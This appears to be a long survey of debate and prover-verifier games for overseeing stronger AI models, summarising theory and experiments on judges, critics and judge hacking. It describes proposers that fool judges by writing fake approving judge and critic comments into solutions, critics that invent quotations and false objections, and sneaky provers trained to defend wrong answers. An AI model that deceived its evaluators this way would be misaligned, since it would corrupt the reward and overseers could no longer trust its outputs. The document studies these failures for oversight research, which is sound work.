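In debate, the judge stays fixed and a second player protects it from being misled by the first. A prover-verifier game instead trains the judge, called the verifier. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues reward the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. They reward the prover, a more powerful model, whenever the verifier says yes, whether or not that is correct. The players' interests agree when the right answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

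In one example of a prover-verifier game, the verifier must decide whether a picture contains a blue plus sign, but it can look at only part of the picture. The prover sends coordinates, and the verifier looks there. When there is no blue plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the patch that looks most like one. A good verifier has learned to use the prover's messages without having to trust them, so it rejects that patch.

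The aim is a verifier with two properties, both borrowed from the theory of proofs:

- completeness: when the right answer is yes, some prover can convince the verifier;
- soundness: when the right answer is no, no prover can.

Whether the game produces complete and sound protocols depends on which player chooses its strategy first. A strategy here is a general rule, such as "look at the coordinates and accept only a complete plus". If the verifier commits to its strategy before seeing the particular question, and the prover then responds as well as it can, the resulting equilibria, called Stackelberg equilibria, are exactly the complete and sound protocols. The prover would exploit any gap in the verifier's strategy, which would lower the verifier's reward.

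Other orders of play fail. If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn to infer the correct answer from any informative message, so the prover does best by sending uninformative ones. If the verifier sees the question before choosing a strategy, it can choose to always give that question's answer and ignore the prover. If both choose at once, a good protocol is an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

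Kenton and colleagues' judge also has a strategy before the players adapt to it, but it hasn't been trained to anticipate them. That training would require a way to tell the judge when a player has fooled it. Anil and colleagues use the correct answers for this. They also assume that at least one strategy the verifier could learn is complete and sound.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, extended the game to written solutions of mathematics problems. A single prover model plays either a "helpful" role, rewarded most for correct and convincing solutions, or a "sneaky" role, rewarded most for incorrect and convincing ones. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Their theorem again links verifier-leading equilibria to completeness and soundness, but their version of completeness also requires the helpful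 prover to be right about every problem. One set of weights therefore has to learn both to find answers and to explain them simply. In their training runs this lowered accuracy somewhat, a loss they call the legibility tax.

### Separating the solver from the translator

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) use separate models to solve problems and to make the solutions checkable. They first train a solver only to get answers right, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's work in a form that a weaker verifier can check. In its faithful role, the translator earns reward for keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier. In its sneaky role, it earns reward for convincing the verifier of a wrong answer, and it receives the correct answer so that it can avoid giving it. The verifier earns reward for distinguishing right answers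 from wrong ones.

Their theorem concerns the version of the game in which the verifier leads. The players are at an equilibrium if and only if three things are true:

- the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer;
- the verifier accepts its translation whenever that answer is correct;
- the verifier rejects every solution whose answer is wrong, whoever wrote it.

The theorem does not require the solver to be correct. If the solver gets a problem wrong, the faithful translator presents the wrong answer as well as it can, and the verifier rejects it.

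Kim and Lee's proof assumes that some verifier classifies every solution correctly. A verifier that could solve all the problems itself would meet this assumption, even if it ignored the translator's reasoning and checked only the final answer. If the translations become easier to follow, it is because the experiments use a small verifier that needs help, a limit the theorem does not model. "Correct" also refers only to the final answer, so a bad argument for a true conclusion counts as a correct solution.

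### How the games differ

| | Debate | Prover-estimator debate | Prover-verifier game | Decoupled version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who earns reward, and for what | Both players, for winning the judge's verdict | The prover for spotting errors in the estimator's probabilities, the estimator for avoiding them | The prover for convincing the verifier, the verifier for being right | The translator for convincing the verifier in its assigned role, the verifier for being right |
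| Where ground truth enters | Not in training, but the theory assumes a judge that makes no mistakes | Through human verdicts in the last round, which the theory treats as true | In the verifier's reward, and in Kirchner and colleagues' version also in the prover's | In training the solver, the verifier and the sneaky translator |
| Whether the critic may lie | Yes, if the judge will believe it | It may give false probabilities, but loses reward if the prover exposes them | There is no critic; the prover is free to argue for false answers | There is no critic; the sneaky translator has to argue for false answers |
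| What developers keep | The proposer's first answer | The prover's answer | The prover and the verifier | The solver and the faithful translator |

Debaters may lie, but Irving and colleagues hoped that at equilibrium neither would, because the other would expose it. They pointed out that nobody assigns a debater a false position to defend. Kirchner and colleagues do assign one of their players false solutions to defend, which they can do because the verifier learns from labels that mark which solutions were lies. In debate, only the opponent's reply protects the judge from a convincing lie, and in the simplest version of Kenton and colleagues' game the critic speaks last, so the proposer cannot answer a lie from the critic.

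### When there is no correct label

One question from the first section is whether a good result on a deception test gives any reason to trust a far more capable future model. The min-max formula still applies here, because it needs only a judge that gives scores. It describes the players' incentives, but not whether the judge's scores are good. The 2ε bound also still holds formally, but nobody can measure ε without knowing what the scores should be.

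The theorems about debate need stronger assumptions. Most of them treat human judgement as an oracle that gives one fixed answer to each simple question, and they count that answer as the truth. A debate about the deception test might end on the claim that the test situations resemble the future model's situation in the ways that matter. This claim is short and clear, but unlike the value of a pixel or the primality of a small number, it is something two competent judges could disagree about, and one judge might answer differently if a player worded it differently. Irving and colleagues foresaw some of this, and warned that their result might not hold where reasoning is informal or people cannot state their criteria.

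Developers could define the right answer as whatever careful experts would say. The guarantees would then be about the experts' opinions, including any mistakes they share. If the experts all tend to be too optimistic about new safety methods, even a perfectly played debate will produce overly optimistic answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists good human input among the conditions debate must meet before it can supply the right training reward. The others are a solution to obfuscated arguments and some guarantee that training explores enough of the possible strategies.

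Prover-estimator debate also needs a rule, agreed in advance, for combining subclaims into a verdict on the main claim, such as accepting the claim if most of the studies support it. But conceptual disputes are often about how much each consideration should count.

Some conceptual arguments may be stable and others not. Under the Alignment Research Center's worst-case rule, a plan has to work in every coherent scenario, so the claim that it works depends on a long list of subclaims, any one of which could make it false. This makes the argument very unstable, and an honest proposer could not count on winning with it. The claim that the plan fails needs only one coherent scenario in which it does. The theory therefore supports using these games to refute such plans more than to approve them.

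An argument that rests on several separate considerations is more stable, but this protects only against errors that are independent of each other. Suppose all five reasons someone gives for trusting the deception test assume that a model behaves the same way when it suspects it is being tested. If the assumption is false, the critic can reach the flaw by attacking any of them. But a judge that wrongly accepts the assumption will accept it every time, so repeating the debate will not help.

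*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a protocol can produce the right verdict and keep each statement locally accurate without controlling what else the exchange conveys. For example, a proposer could defend a sound plan with true reports of its successes and still leave readers more confident in it than the evidence justifies.

Prover-verifier games lose more than debate does when correct answers are unknown, because their rules require labels. Without them, developers cannot compute the verifier's reward or tell whether a sneaky prover has argued for a wrong answer, as it is meant to. They could use expert ratings as labels, and soundness would then mean that no prover can get the verifier to accept what the experts would reject. That guarantee may be useful, but it would be only as good as the ratings, and the verifier would have to extend them to arguments no expert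 has seen.

One condition in Kim and Lee's theorem, that a translation keeps the solver's answer, needs no ground truth because it depends only on the two texts. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answers. With an alignment plan, someone has to decide whether the simpler version still makes the same argument, including the qualifications it depends on. People can often settle this without agreeing on whether the plan would work. That makes faithfulness a more realistic training target than correctness, although a faithful and readable version of a bad plan would still pass.

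## Experiments that add a critic without training anyone

The theorems assume that players play optimally. To learn how real models play, researchers can show the judge a critique, without training any model, and measure whether the judge's verdicts improve. This costs much less than a training run and lets researchers change one part of the game at a time.

### Debates about a hidden text

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave two models a science-fiction story and a question about it, and had each argue for one of two possible answers. The judge could not read the story and saw only the arguments, including quotations that a program had checked against the text. Model judges chose the right answer 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent with no help. In a one-sided version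 called consultancy, a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Model judges scored 54 per cent in this version and human judges 78 per cent.

Khan and colleagues also used best-of-N sampling to make the players more persuasive without training them. A model writes N versions of an argument, and a second model picks the one it rates most likely to persuade the judge. The method made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy.

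Part of debate's advantage may have come from the quotations, which gave the judge information it lacked. A judge of alignment proposals can usually read the whole proposal but may not be able to assess it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, therefore tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, code and logic problems that the judge could read in full. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But when the judge could read everything, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone, and best-of-N sampling had little effect.

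Both studies mainly measured whether the judge chose correctly between two given answers, but self-play is supposed to improve the proposals themselves. Two groups studied this in 2026, using proposers that write their own answers and judges that can see the whole problem.

### Imitating self-play by sampling

In July 2026 Arcadia Alignment published an experiment that uses best-of-N sampling as a stand-in for training. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Generating this tree took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 per question. The researchers then asked a weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, whether a solution was correct, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the score. Judging cost about $3 more per question.

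Training would make high-scoring solutions more likely. Best-of-N sampling imitates this by drawing *n* solutions at random from the pool, with repeats allowed, and keeping the one with the highest score. Nobody has to carry out the draws, because a formula gives the probabilities. If rank 1 is the lowest score in a pool of *N* solutions and rank *N* the highest, the chance of keeping the solution with rank *r* is:

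P(*r*) = (*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

The first term is the chance that every draw ranks at or below *r*, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below *r*. With *n* = 1 every solution is equally likely, and a larger *n* means stronger optimisation.

The critic's formula is the same, except that it has its own number of draws, *m*, and the ranking is reversed because lower scores are better for the critic. The calculation first averages each solution's scores over its critiques, weighting each critique by how likely the critic is to choose it. It then ranks the solutions by these averages and applies the formula to find how likely the proposer is to choose each one. The proposer's accuracy is the sum of these probabilities over the solutions that are correct according to the answer key.

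Here is an invented case with three solutions and two critiques of each.

| Solution | Judge's scores after the two critiques | Average with *m* = 1 | Average with *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.625 |
| B, wrong, with a flaw that one critique misses | 1.0 and 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| C, obviously wrong | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.225 |

With two draws, the critic uses its more damaging critique three times out of four, which moves solution A from second to first in the judge's ranking. A proposer that also has two draws keeps A with probability 1/3 when A is second and 5/9 when it is first. If the proposer has ten draws, these probabilities become about 2 per cent and 98 per cent. Strong optimisation therefore makes the proposer more likely to keep whichever solution the judge ranks first, whether the ranking is right or wrong.

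Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean (a language in which a computer can check proofs), and ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. It chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly more than 5 per cent but no more than 60 per cent of the time, to leave room for improvement.

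### Critics helped, but stronger critics did not

When the researchers optimised the proposer against the judge alone on the programming problems, its win rate rose but its accuracy fell. Some of the 50 solutions were wrong but looked right to the judge, and selection favoured them, which is judge hacking without any training. The judge was more reliable on the ARC puzzles, where the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

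Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and the Lean proofs, lowering the win rate and raising accuracy. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles. On the Lean proofs, the rebuttal lowered accuracy and raised the win rate, so it mainly helped the proposer defend bad proofs.

The critic and rebuttal also added text, which might have helped by itself. Arcadia Alignment tested this by having a proposer without a critic write reasoning as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles, but the extra reasoning helped more on the Lean proofs.

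Optimising the critic as well, by keeping the best of ten critiques, made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy, and the same was true of optimising the rebuttal. Results were similar with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen more randomly. If this also held in training, developers could instruct a fixed model to criticise instead of training the critic. That would remove much of the reason for self-play, in which the critic is supposed to improve along with the proposer.

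### Why the null result may not last

Arcadia Alignment does not conclude that training the critic is useless. A fixed critic may be good enough until the proposer learns to exploit it, and best-of-N sampling may be too weak to make that happen. The questions may also have been too easy, since accuracy on two of the three sets was close to its ceiling once the game included a rebuttal. A small benefit would also have been hard to detect, because the estimates for a strongly optimised critic depend on only a few of its 50 critiques, which makes them noisiest where the effect should be largest.

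A follow-up comment on the post separates two ways extra critiques can help. Researchers can average the judge's score over many critiques, which gives a steadier estimate of a solution's quality, or they can pick the most damaging critique. Averaging helped a lot, but picking the most damaging critique added very little, except on the programming problems with a rebuttal. The main results for the "unoptimised" critic already average over 50 critiques, so the experiment shows that many ordinary critiques are enough. A training run that used only one critique per solution would get a noisier reward.

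The overall average also hides differences between questions. A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, which Arcadia Alignment attributes to critics computing a counterexample. In its main illustration, a program has to calculate how many random moves a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the one example it checked. Two critiques tested the formula on a star with two arms of length 1, for which it gives 6. The weaker critique also calculated 6, and the judge still gave the solution a score of 0.59. The stronger one calculated 4 and reported a contradiction, and the judge lowered the score to 0.

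The correct value is 5. The walker needs one move to reach the first tip, one to return to the centre, and an average of three more to reach the other tip. Both critiques got the sum wrong, and optimisation favoured the one whose mistake happened to count against the formula. The judge reached the right verdict by accepting an argument it had not checked. On another problem, even the best of ten critiques contained no working counterexample, and optimising the critic made the proposer less accurate.

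### When a critique helps a weak judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the judge's verdicts rather than the proposer's accuracy. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1. In each of five pairings, one model played both proposer and critic, and it was better than the judge at solving the problems.

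The critic reads the proposer's answer and decides whether to agree with it. Both then speak for two rounds, and the judge rules on the answer. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer alone. Because neither version forces a model to defend an answer it thinks is wrong, open consultancy is harder to beat than the consultancy of the 2024 studies, where the consultant often had to argue for a false answer.

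The study scores judges by macro-F1 because a judge that accepts nearly every answer can score misleadingly well on plain accuracy. F1 measures how well a judge recognises one class of answers, such as the wrong ones. It is twice the number of answers the judge correctly puts in the class, divided by the sum of the number it puts there and the number that belong there. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong answers.

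Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct and a judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 60 per cent. Its F1 is 120/160, or 0.75, for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.375. A second judge that accepts 55 of the 60 correct answers and rejects 20 of the 40 wrong ones has an accuracy of 75 per cent and a macro-F1 of about 0.72.

The last two columns of the table below give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own. A Claude model labeled the verdicts based on the judge's written explanations, and no person checked the labels.

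| Debater and judge | Task | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Own checking, consultancy | Own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 82% | 31% |
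| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | 67% | 53% |

Debate raised macro-F1 by about 0.14 to 0.16 for the first three pairings and had no clear effect on the other two. In the first three, judges accepted wrong answers less often without rejecting many more correct ones. This is useful for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the proposer for it. A second consultant did not produce the same benefit in the two Qwen pairings, so the critic contributed more than extra text.

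Some of the gain reflects how badly the judge did without a critic. For the larger Qwen pairing, simplifying the judge's prompt reduced the gain from 14 points to about 7, and using a judge as large as the debater reduced it to about 3. With both changes, the gain was 2 points, which could have been chance. The gain shrank because the score without a critic rose, while the score with one stayed between 0.83 and 0.85.

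In a comment on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the authors' blog post about the work, another researcher objected that macro-F1 could favour debate because it gives a higher score to a judge that divides its verdicts more evenly, even if they are guesses, and consultancy pushes judges towards accepting. Elasky replied that this effect would explain only about one point of the gain for the larger Qwen pairing. Plain accuracy also rose, by about 11 points in both puzzle pairings and 8 points for the larger Qwen pairing on code.

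A June 2026 update to the post added mathematics problems, which brought the total to eight combinations of models and tasks. Debate beat consultancy in five of them, but one of the new successes is weaker than it looks. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 with a consultant, 0.746 with a debate, and 0.750 when it read the answer with no arguments. Debate beat consultancy there only because the consultant's defence had misled the judge.

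### The critic-judge gap

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the three successful pairings from the two failures. The first is a critic-judge gap: the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is without a critique. In the failed pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. Every debater model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage alone did not predict success.

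The second condition is that the judge checks the critic's objections. The gpt-oss judge checked the answers itself in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but in only 31 per cent after debate. In debates, it seems to have summarised the two speakers and chosen between them.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. It also included only five pairings, and the successful models were generally the more capable ones.

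The successful judges may not have been very independent either. After they read the critic, their macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. On code, the larger Qwen pairing's judge had a recall (the share of answers of a given kind that it recognises) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics probably make more mistakes on harder questions, which would explain some of the difference. But the authors concede in the post that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic's superior ability, with the judge mostly approving its verdict. A judge that defers this much helps only if the critic is trying to give the correct answer.

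### One success and one failure

The success comes from the larger Qwen pairing. The task was to build a tree, a branching network, with *n* points, so that the sizes of all its subtrees add up to a given total. A point's subtree consists of that point and everything below it. The proposer's program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which occurs when all the points except the root hang directly from it. Without a critic, the judge checked the program on the examples in the question and a trivial case, and accepted it.

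The critic pointed out the correct minimum, which showed the judge where to look. The judge then invented a test that neither player had tried, with three points and a total of 3. The program should have reported that no such tree exists, but it produced one whose subtree sizes add up to 5. The judge rejected the program, and the hidden tests confirmed that it was wrong.

In the failure, which came from the gpt-oss pairing, the program printed 4 for the input 0, but the correct output was 1. The critic identified this input in its last speech but gave the program's output as 0. The judge drew up a table that included a special rule for the input 0, which the program did not have, and accepted the program with 99 per cent confidence. Running the code on the critic's example would have exposed the error, even though the critic had misstated the output.

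In both cases the critic made a claim specific enough to test. Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for testable claims like these rather than for disagreement in general. A critic of an alignment plan can sometimes describe a concrete scenario in which the plan fails, as in the builder-breaker game, but the judge can't test that scenario by running a program.

### From answer keys to conceptual questions

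These experiments isolate the effect of a critique well, whereas in a training run the proposals, the critiques and the judge's errors all change together. In nearly all their comparisons, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge the same initial answers with and without a critic, so better verdicts could not come from better proposals.

Arcadia Alignment's procedure selected solutions using only the judge's scores, without the answer key, so researchers could already run it on alignment plans. But on the programming problems, researchers without the key would have seen only the win rate rise, and would probably have counted this as progress. Measuring a critic-judge gap also requires a sample of answers with trusted labels, which for conceptual questions would have to be expert ratings.

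False objections may be a bigger problem on conceptual questions. Critics objected to correct answers in 1 to 2 per cent of the puzzle debates and 3 to 11 per cent of the code debates. Elasky and colleagues suggest the difference arises because a made-up rule for a puzzle conflicts with the worked examples, while a made-up account of what a program does can look plausible to a judge that doesn't run the program. Conceptual arguments rarely come with worked examples, so debates about them are probably more like the code debates.

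Unclear questions also cause problems for debate. In an earlier experiment on the BigCodeBench benchmark, after reading a debate, judges accepted 90 per cent of the answers that failed the tests, compared with 30 per cent after reading only the answer. The researchers blamed the benchmark, and their automated review found flaws in 57 per cent of its tasks, most often instructions with more than one reasonable reading. They could rewrite the instructions and tests, but with a question such as what counts as deception in a model, deciding between the readings is a large part of the work.

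Neither study shows how the players would change under training. Best-of-N sampling only chooses among outputs a model already produces, and it treats each question separately. Training can make a rare behaviour common, and it would especially reinforce a trick that fools the judge on every question. Elasky and colleagues' critic was also free to agree and wasn't rewarded for winning, so the same commenter called the setup a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. Kenton and colleagues tested a critic that is rewarded for winning in their full 2026 training runs.

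## Training both players against a judge that has no answer key

The first researchers to train language models for debate told each player which answer to defend, so training could improve the arguments but not the answers. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an experiment that trained versions of Claude 2 to argue about stories the judge could not read. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1 to 77.7 per cent, but the judge was also learning from the correct answers, and stronger debaters did not clearly make it more accurate.

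In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) kept the judge fixed while training the debaters. They had first fine-tuned the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on people's verdicts. The debater, a much smaller Llama model, wrote two versions of each speech, and training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the speaker's answer. The judge became only about 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved, but training a lone consultant to persuade it brought no such gain. The debaters learned to quote nearly twice as much from the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself.

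Rebutting the opponent contributed little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77 per cent of the time with debates and 75 per cent when the two speakers had not seen each other's arguments, so it mainly benefited from having evidence for both answers side by side.

### One model in two roles

In the Google DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues let the proposer write its own answers. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Working alone, the judge solved about 67 per cent of the held-out validation problems. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon overtook it. Kenton and colleagues wanted this gap because they expect companies to use one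 generation of models to judge the next.

The researchers compared the critic game with a baseline in which the judge read only the proposer's solution. In both, they used an answer key only to measure the results. In a third set-up, the answer key replaced the judge and supplied the reward, which gave a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve.

To train both roles, the algorithm picks one turn of the game at random for each problem. The model plays the game once up to that turn, writes several alternative versions of it, and continues each version to a verdict. The algorithm then reinforces the better versions. In a two-turn game, only about half of each batch trains the proposer. The researchers also cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to a quarter of the baseline's to keep the two-player game stable. Debate therefore took longer to reach its best accuracy.

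### Measuring whether the judge still works

An answer key lets researchers check the judge as well as the proposer. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which depends on four counts: correct solutions the judge accepts (*TP*), wrong solutions it rejects (*TN*), wrong solutions it accepts (*FP*) and correct solutions it rejects (*FN*).

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √[(*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)]

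A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0. The three invented judges below each read 70 correct solutions and 30 wrong ones.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 85% | 0.63 |
| After the proposer learns to fool it | 69 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 74% | 0.29 |
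| After the critic learns to fool it | 20 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 49% | 0.28 |

MCC falls by about the same amount in the last two rows, although one judge accepts too many solutions and the other too few. Like macro-F1, MCC is less easily distorted than accuracy when most solutions are correct. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

### Higher accuracy that lasted

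Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its highest value. Games between players from different stages of training suggest that neither player improved much after that.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-back problems |
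|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and training on true answers, or 2.1 points out of 4.7. The difference is small, and the headline statistic overstates the evidence for it. Kenton and colleagues report a 99.87 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak, but they concede that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They pooled three baseline runs and four debate runs with differing settings, and the result for training on true answers comes from a single run.

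The lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because finding each peak required the answer key. A developer without one would see the baseline's reward climbing and could not tell when to stop, so a run could easily continue long past its best point. A game that holds its accuracy steady makes the stopping time matter less.

### How the proposer fooled a judge on its own

In the baseline, the proposer learned to write the judge's opinion into its solutions. Kenton and colleagues found passages impersonating the judge or the critic in about 90 per cent of solutions 30 per cent of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60 per cent. The proposer also used authoritative language, skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

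In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters, in order, on top of a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and has typed letter 8 before lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the letters left after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes next, counted the possible sets of earlier letters still in the pile, and answered 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch too, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon, so the correct answer is 704. After its calculation, the proposer wrote comments in the voices of a critic who finds no flaws and a judge who finds the logic clean. It added, "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win." The real judge went through the same steps, accepted the assumption about letter 9 and ruled in the proposer's favour.

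This trick doesn't depend on mathematics. A proposer could end an alignment plan with a paragraph in which imaginary reviewers find the plan sound. Learning to persuade also seems to carry over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does. In every set-up with a judge, the gap between reward on training problems and on held-back problems was smaller than in training on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's exploitable errors may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

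Training on a fifth of the problems made reward on them rise faster and hacking begin earlier. That could be a problem for conceptual alignment research, which has far fewer well-posed questions than competition mathematics.

### What the critic learned

The default instruction told the critic to confirm correct solutions and described misleading the judge as a failure of its role. The critic often conceded early in training, but it earned reward only when the judge voted against the proposer, and by late in training it rarely conceded. Kenton and colleagues saw the same adversarial behaviour when they used the instruction that told the critic to attack.

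Some of the critic's attacks were good. In one problem, the proposer had to find the minimum of an expression. It worked out a lower bound for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic replied, within a 100-word limit, that at this value a cubic equation has only one real root, whereas the solution needs three. The judge checked the roots itself, agreed with the critic and rejected the answer.

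Other attacks relied on ambiguities in the wording of a problem, such as whether its numbers had to be real. These occasionally won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. The critic also raised false objections. For example, it claimed that one correct solution contradicted itself in handling a special case, but the judge reworked the algebra and accepted the solution.

In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues hope for a critic that argues like a committed defence attorney, as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They found that their critic fell short of this ideal. It wrote in bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject solutions because of supposedly catastrophic flaws.

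### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs, the critic could write as much as it liked. Its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long critiques. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed.

A critic that wins too often stops giving the proposer useful feedback. A harsh judge that accepts 30 per cent of correct solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones can still train the proposer. But if the critic gets so good at fooling the judge that both rates fall to 1 per cent, the judge is no more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one. Its votes then differ only by chance, so the proposer has nothing to learn from them.

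Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing the reward of any player that exceeded the limit. The limits did not apply to private reasoning, so the critic could still search for flaws at length. All three limits gave similar accuracy, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. The researchers think that, with current models, a critic will probably hack the judge unless the rules restrict it.

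The 150-word limit also prevents useful criticism, because a subtle error may take longer to explain and the judge may then miss it. This problem is probably worse for conceptual questions than for mathematical ones. One false step can invalidate a mathematical answer, and a critic can often point to it in a sentence. An objection to an alignment plan may need a scenario, an explanation of why the plan fails in it, and a reply to the obvious fix. For example, the human simulator in the builder-breaker game would be hard to explain in 150 words to a judge who is new to the idea.

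Developers would also find it harder to choose a limit. On mathematics, they can compare limits by checking the proposer's accuracy. Without an answer key, they would still notice if a critic won almost every round, but they could not tell whether the critic was fooling the judge or the proposals were bad.

### A weaker judge and the right of reply

The proposer in these games could not answer the critic. When Kenton and colleagues let it write a rebuttal, preliminary runs with the ordinary judge showed no improvement. In a similar result without training, Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals from their debates made no measurable difference to the judge's verdicts.

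The rebuttal did help a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. Its MCC held up best with a critique and a rebuttal, less well with only a critique, and worst with neither, and the proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, that accuracy nearly matched the level reached with the ordinary judge and only a critique.

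The players' behaviour was less encouraging. With the weakened judge, the critic mostly invented quotations from the proposer's solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Nearly all of the critic's valid points concerned copying mistakes. The proposer used its rebuttal to accuse the critic, again in bold type and capital letters. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading both sides. The proposer can easily expose a false quotation if it is allowed to reply, and the same should be true when the critic misquotes an alignment plan.

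Kenton and colleagues also state that hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the model in training. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) examined whether the gap between judge and model matters more than the judge itself. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics, without a critic, in twelve pairings with judges of different sizes. The judges accepted more and more answers, but no pairing showed a clear gain in accuracy on new problems. Training on true answers raised the larger model's accuracy by about 5 points.

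A model with 0.5 billion parameters fooled a 3-billion-parameter judge about 3.5 times sooner than a 1.5-billion model fooled a 7-billion judge, even though the 3-billion judge had the larger lead over its opponent. How thoroughly a model fooled its judge was related to how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones before training. Judges of similar size also differed widely. Late in training, three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from different model families, accepted 47, 76 and 89 per cent of the 0.5-billion model's wrong answers.

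These results do not refute Kenton and colleagues, because twelve pairings are too few to distinguish the two explanations statistically, and only one judge was smaller than the model it judged. The results do suggest that developers should measure how well a judge separates good work from bad before training anything against it.

### Telling the players to mislead

To test whether the game could overcome deliberate deception, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a hidden mistake and a wrong final answer. At first it followed the instruction, sometimes clumsily, and one solution mentioned that it was supposed to be wrong. As training continued, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as in the ordinary runs. This happened with and without a critic, but without one the proposer then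 went on to hack the judge, as in the ordinary baseline.

In some runs with the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to bring about the wrong verdict by defending wrong solutions and attacking correct ones. Training did not stop the critic from inventing errors, and the judge continued to accept them. The proposer still reached roughly the same peak accuracy as when both players had ordinary instructions.

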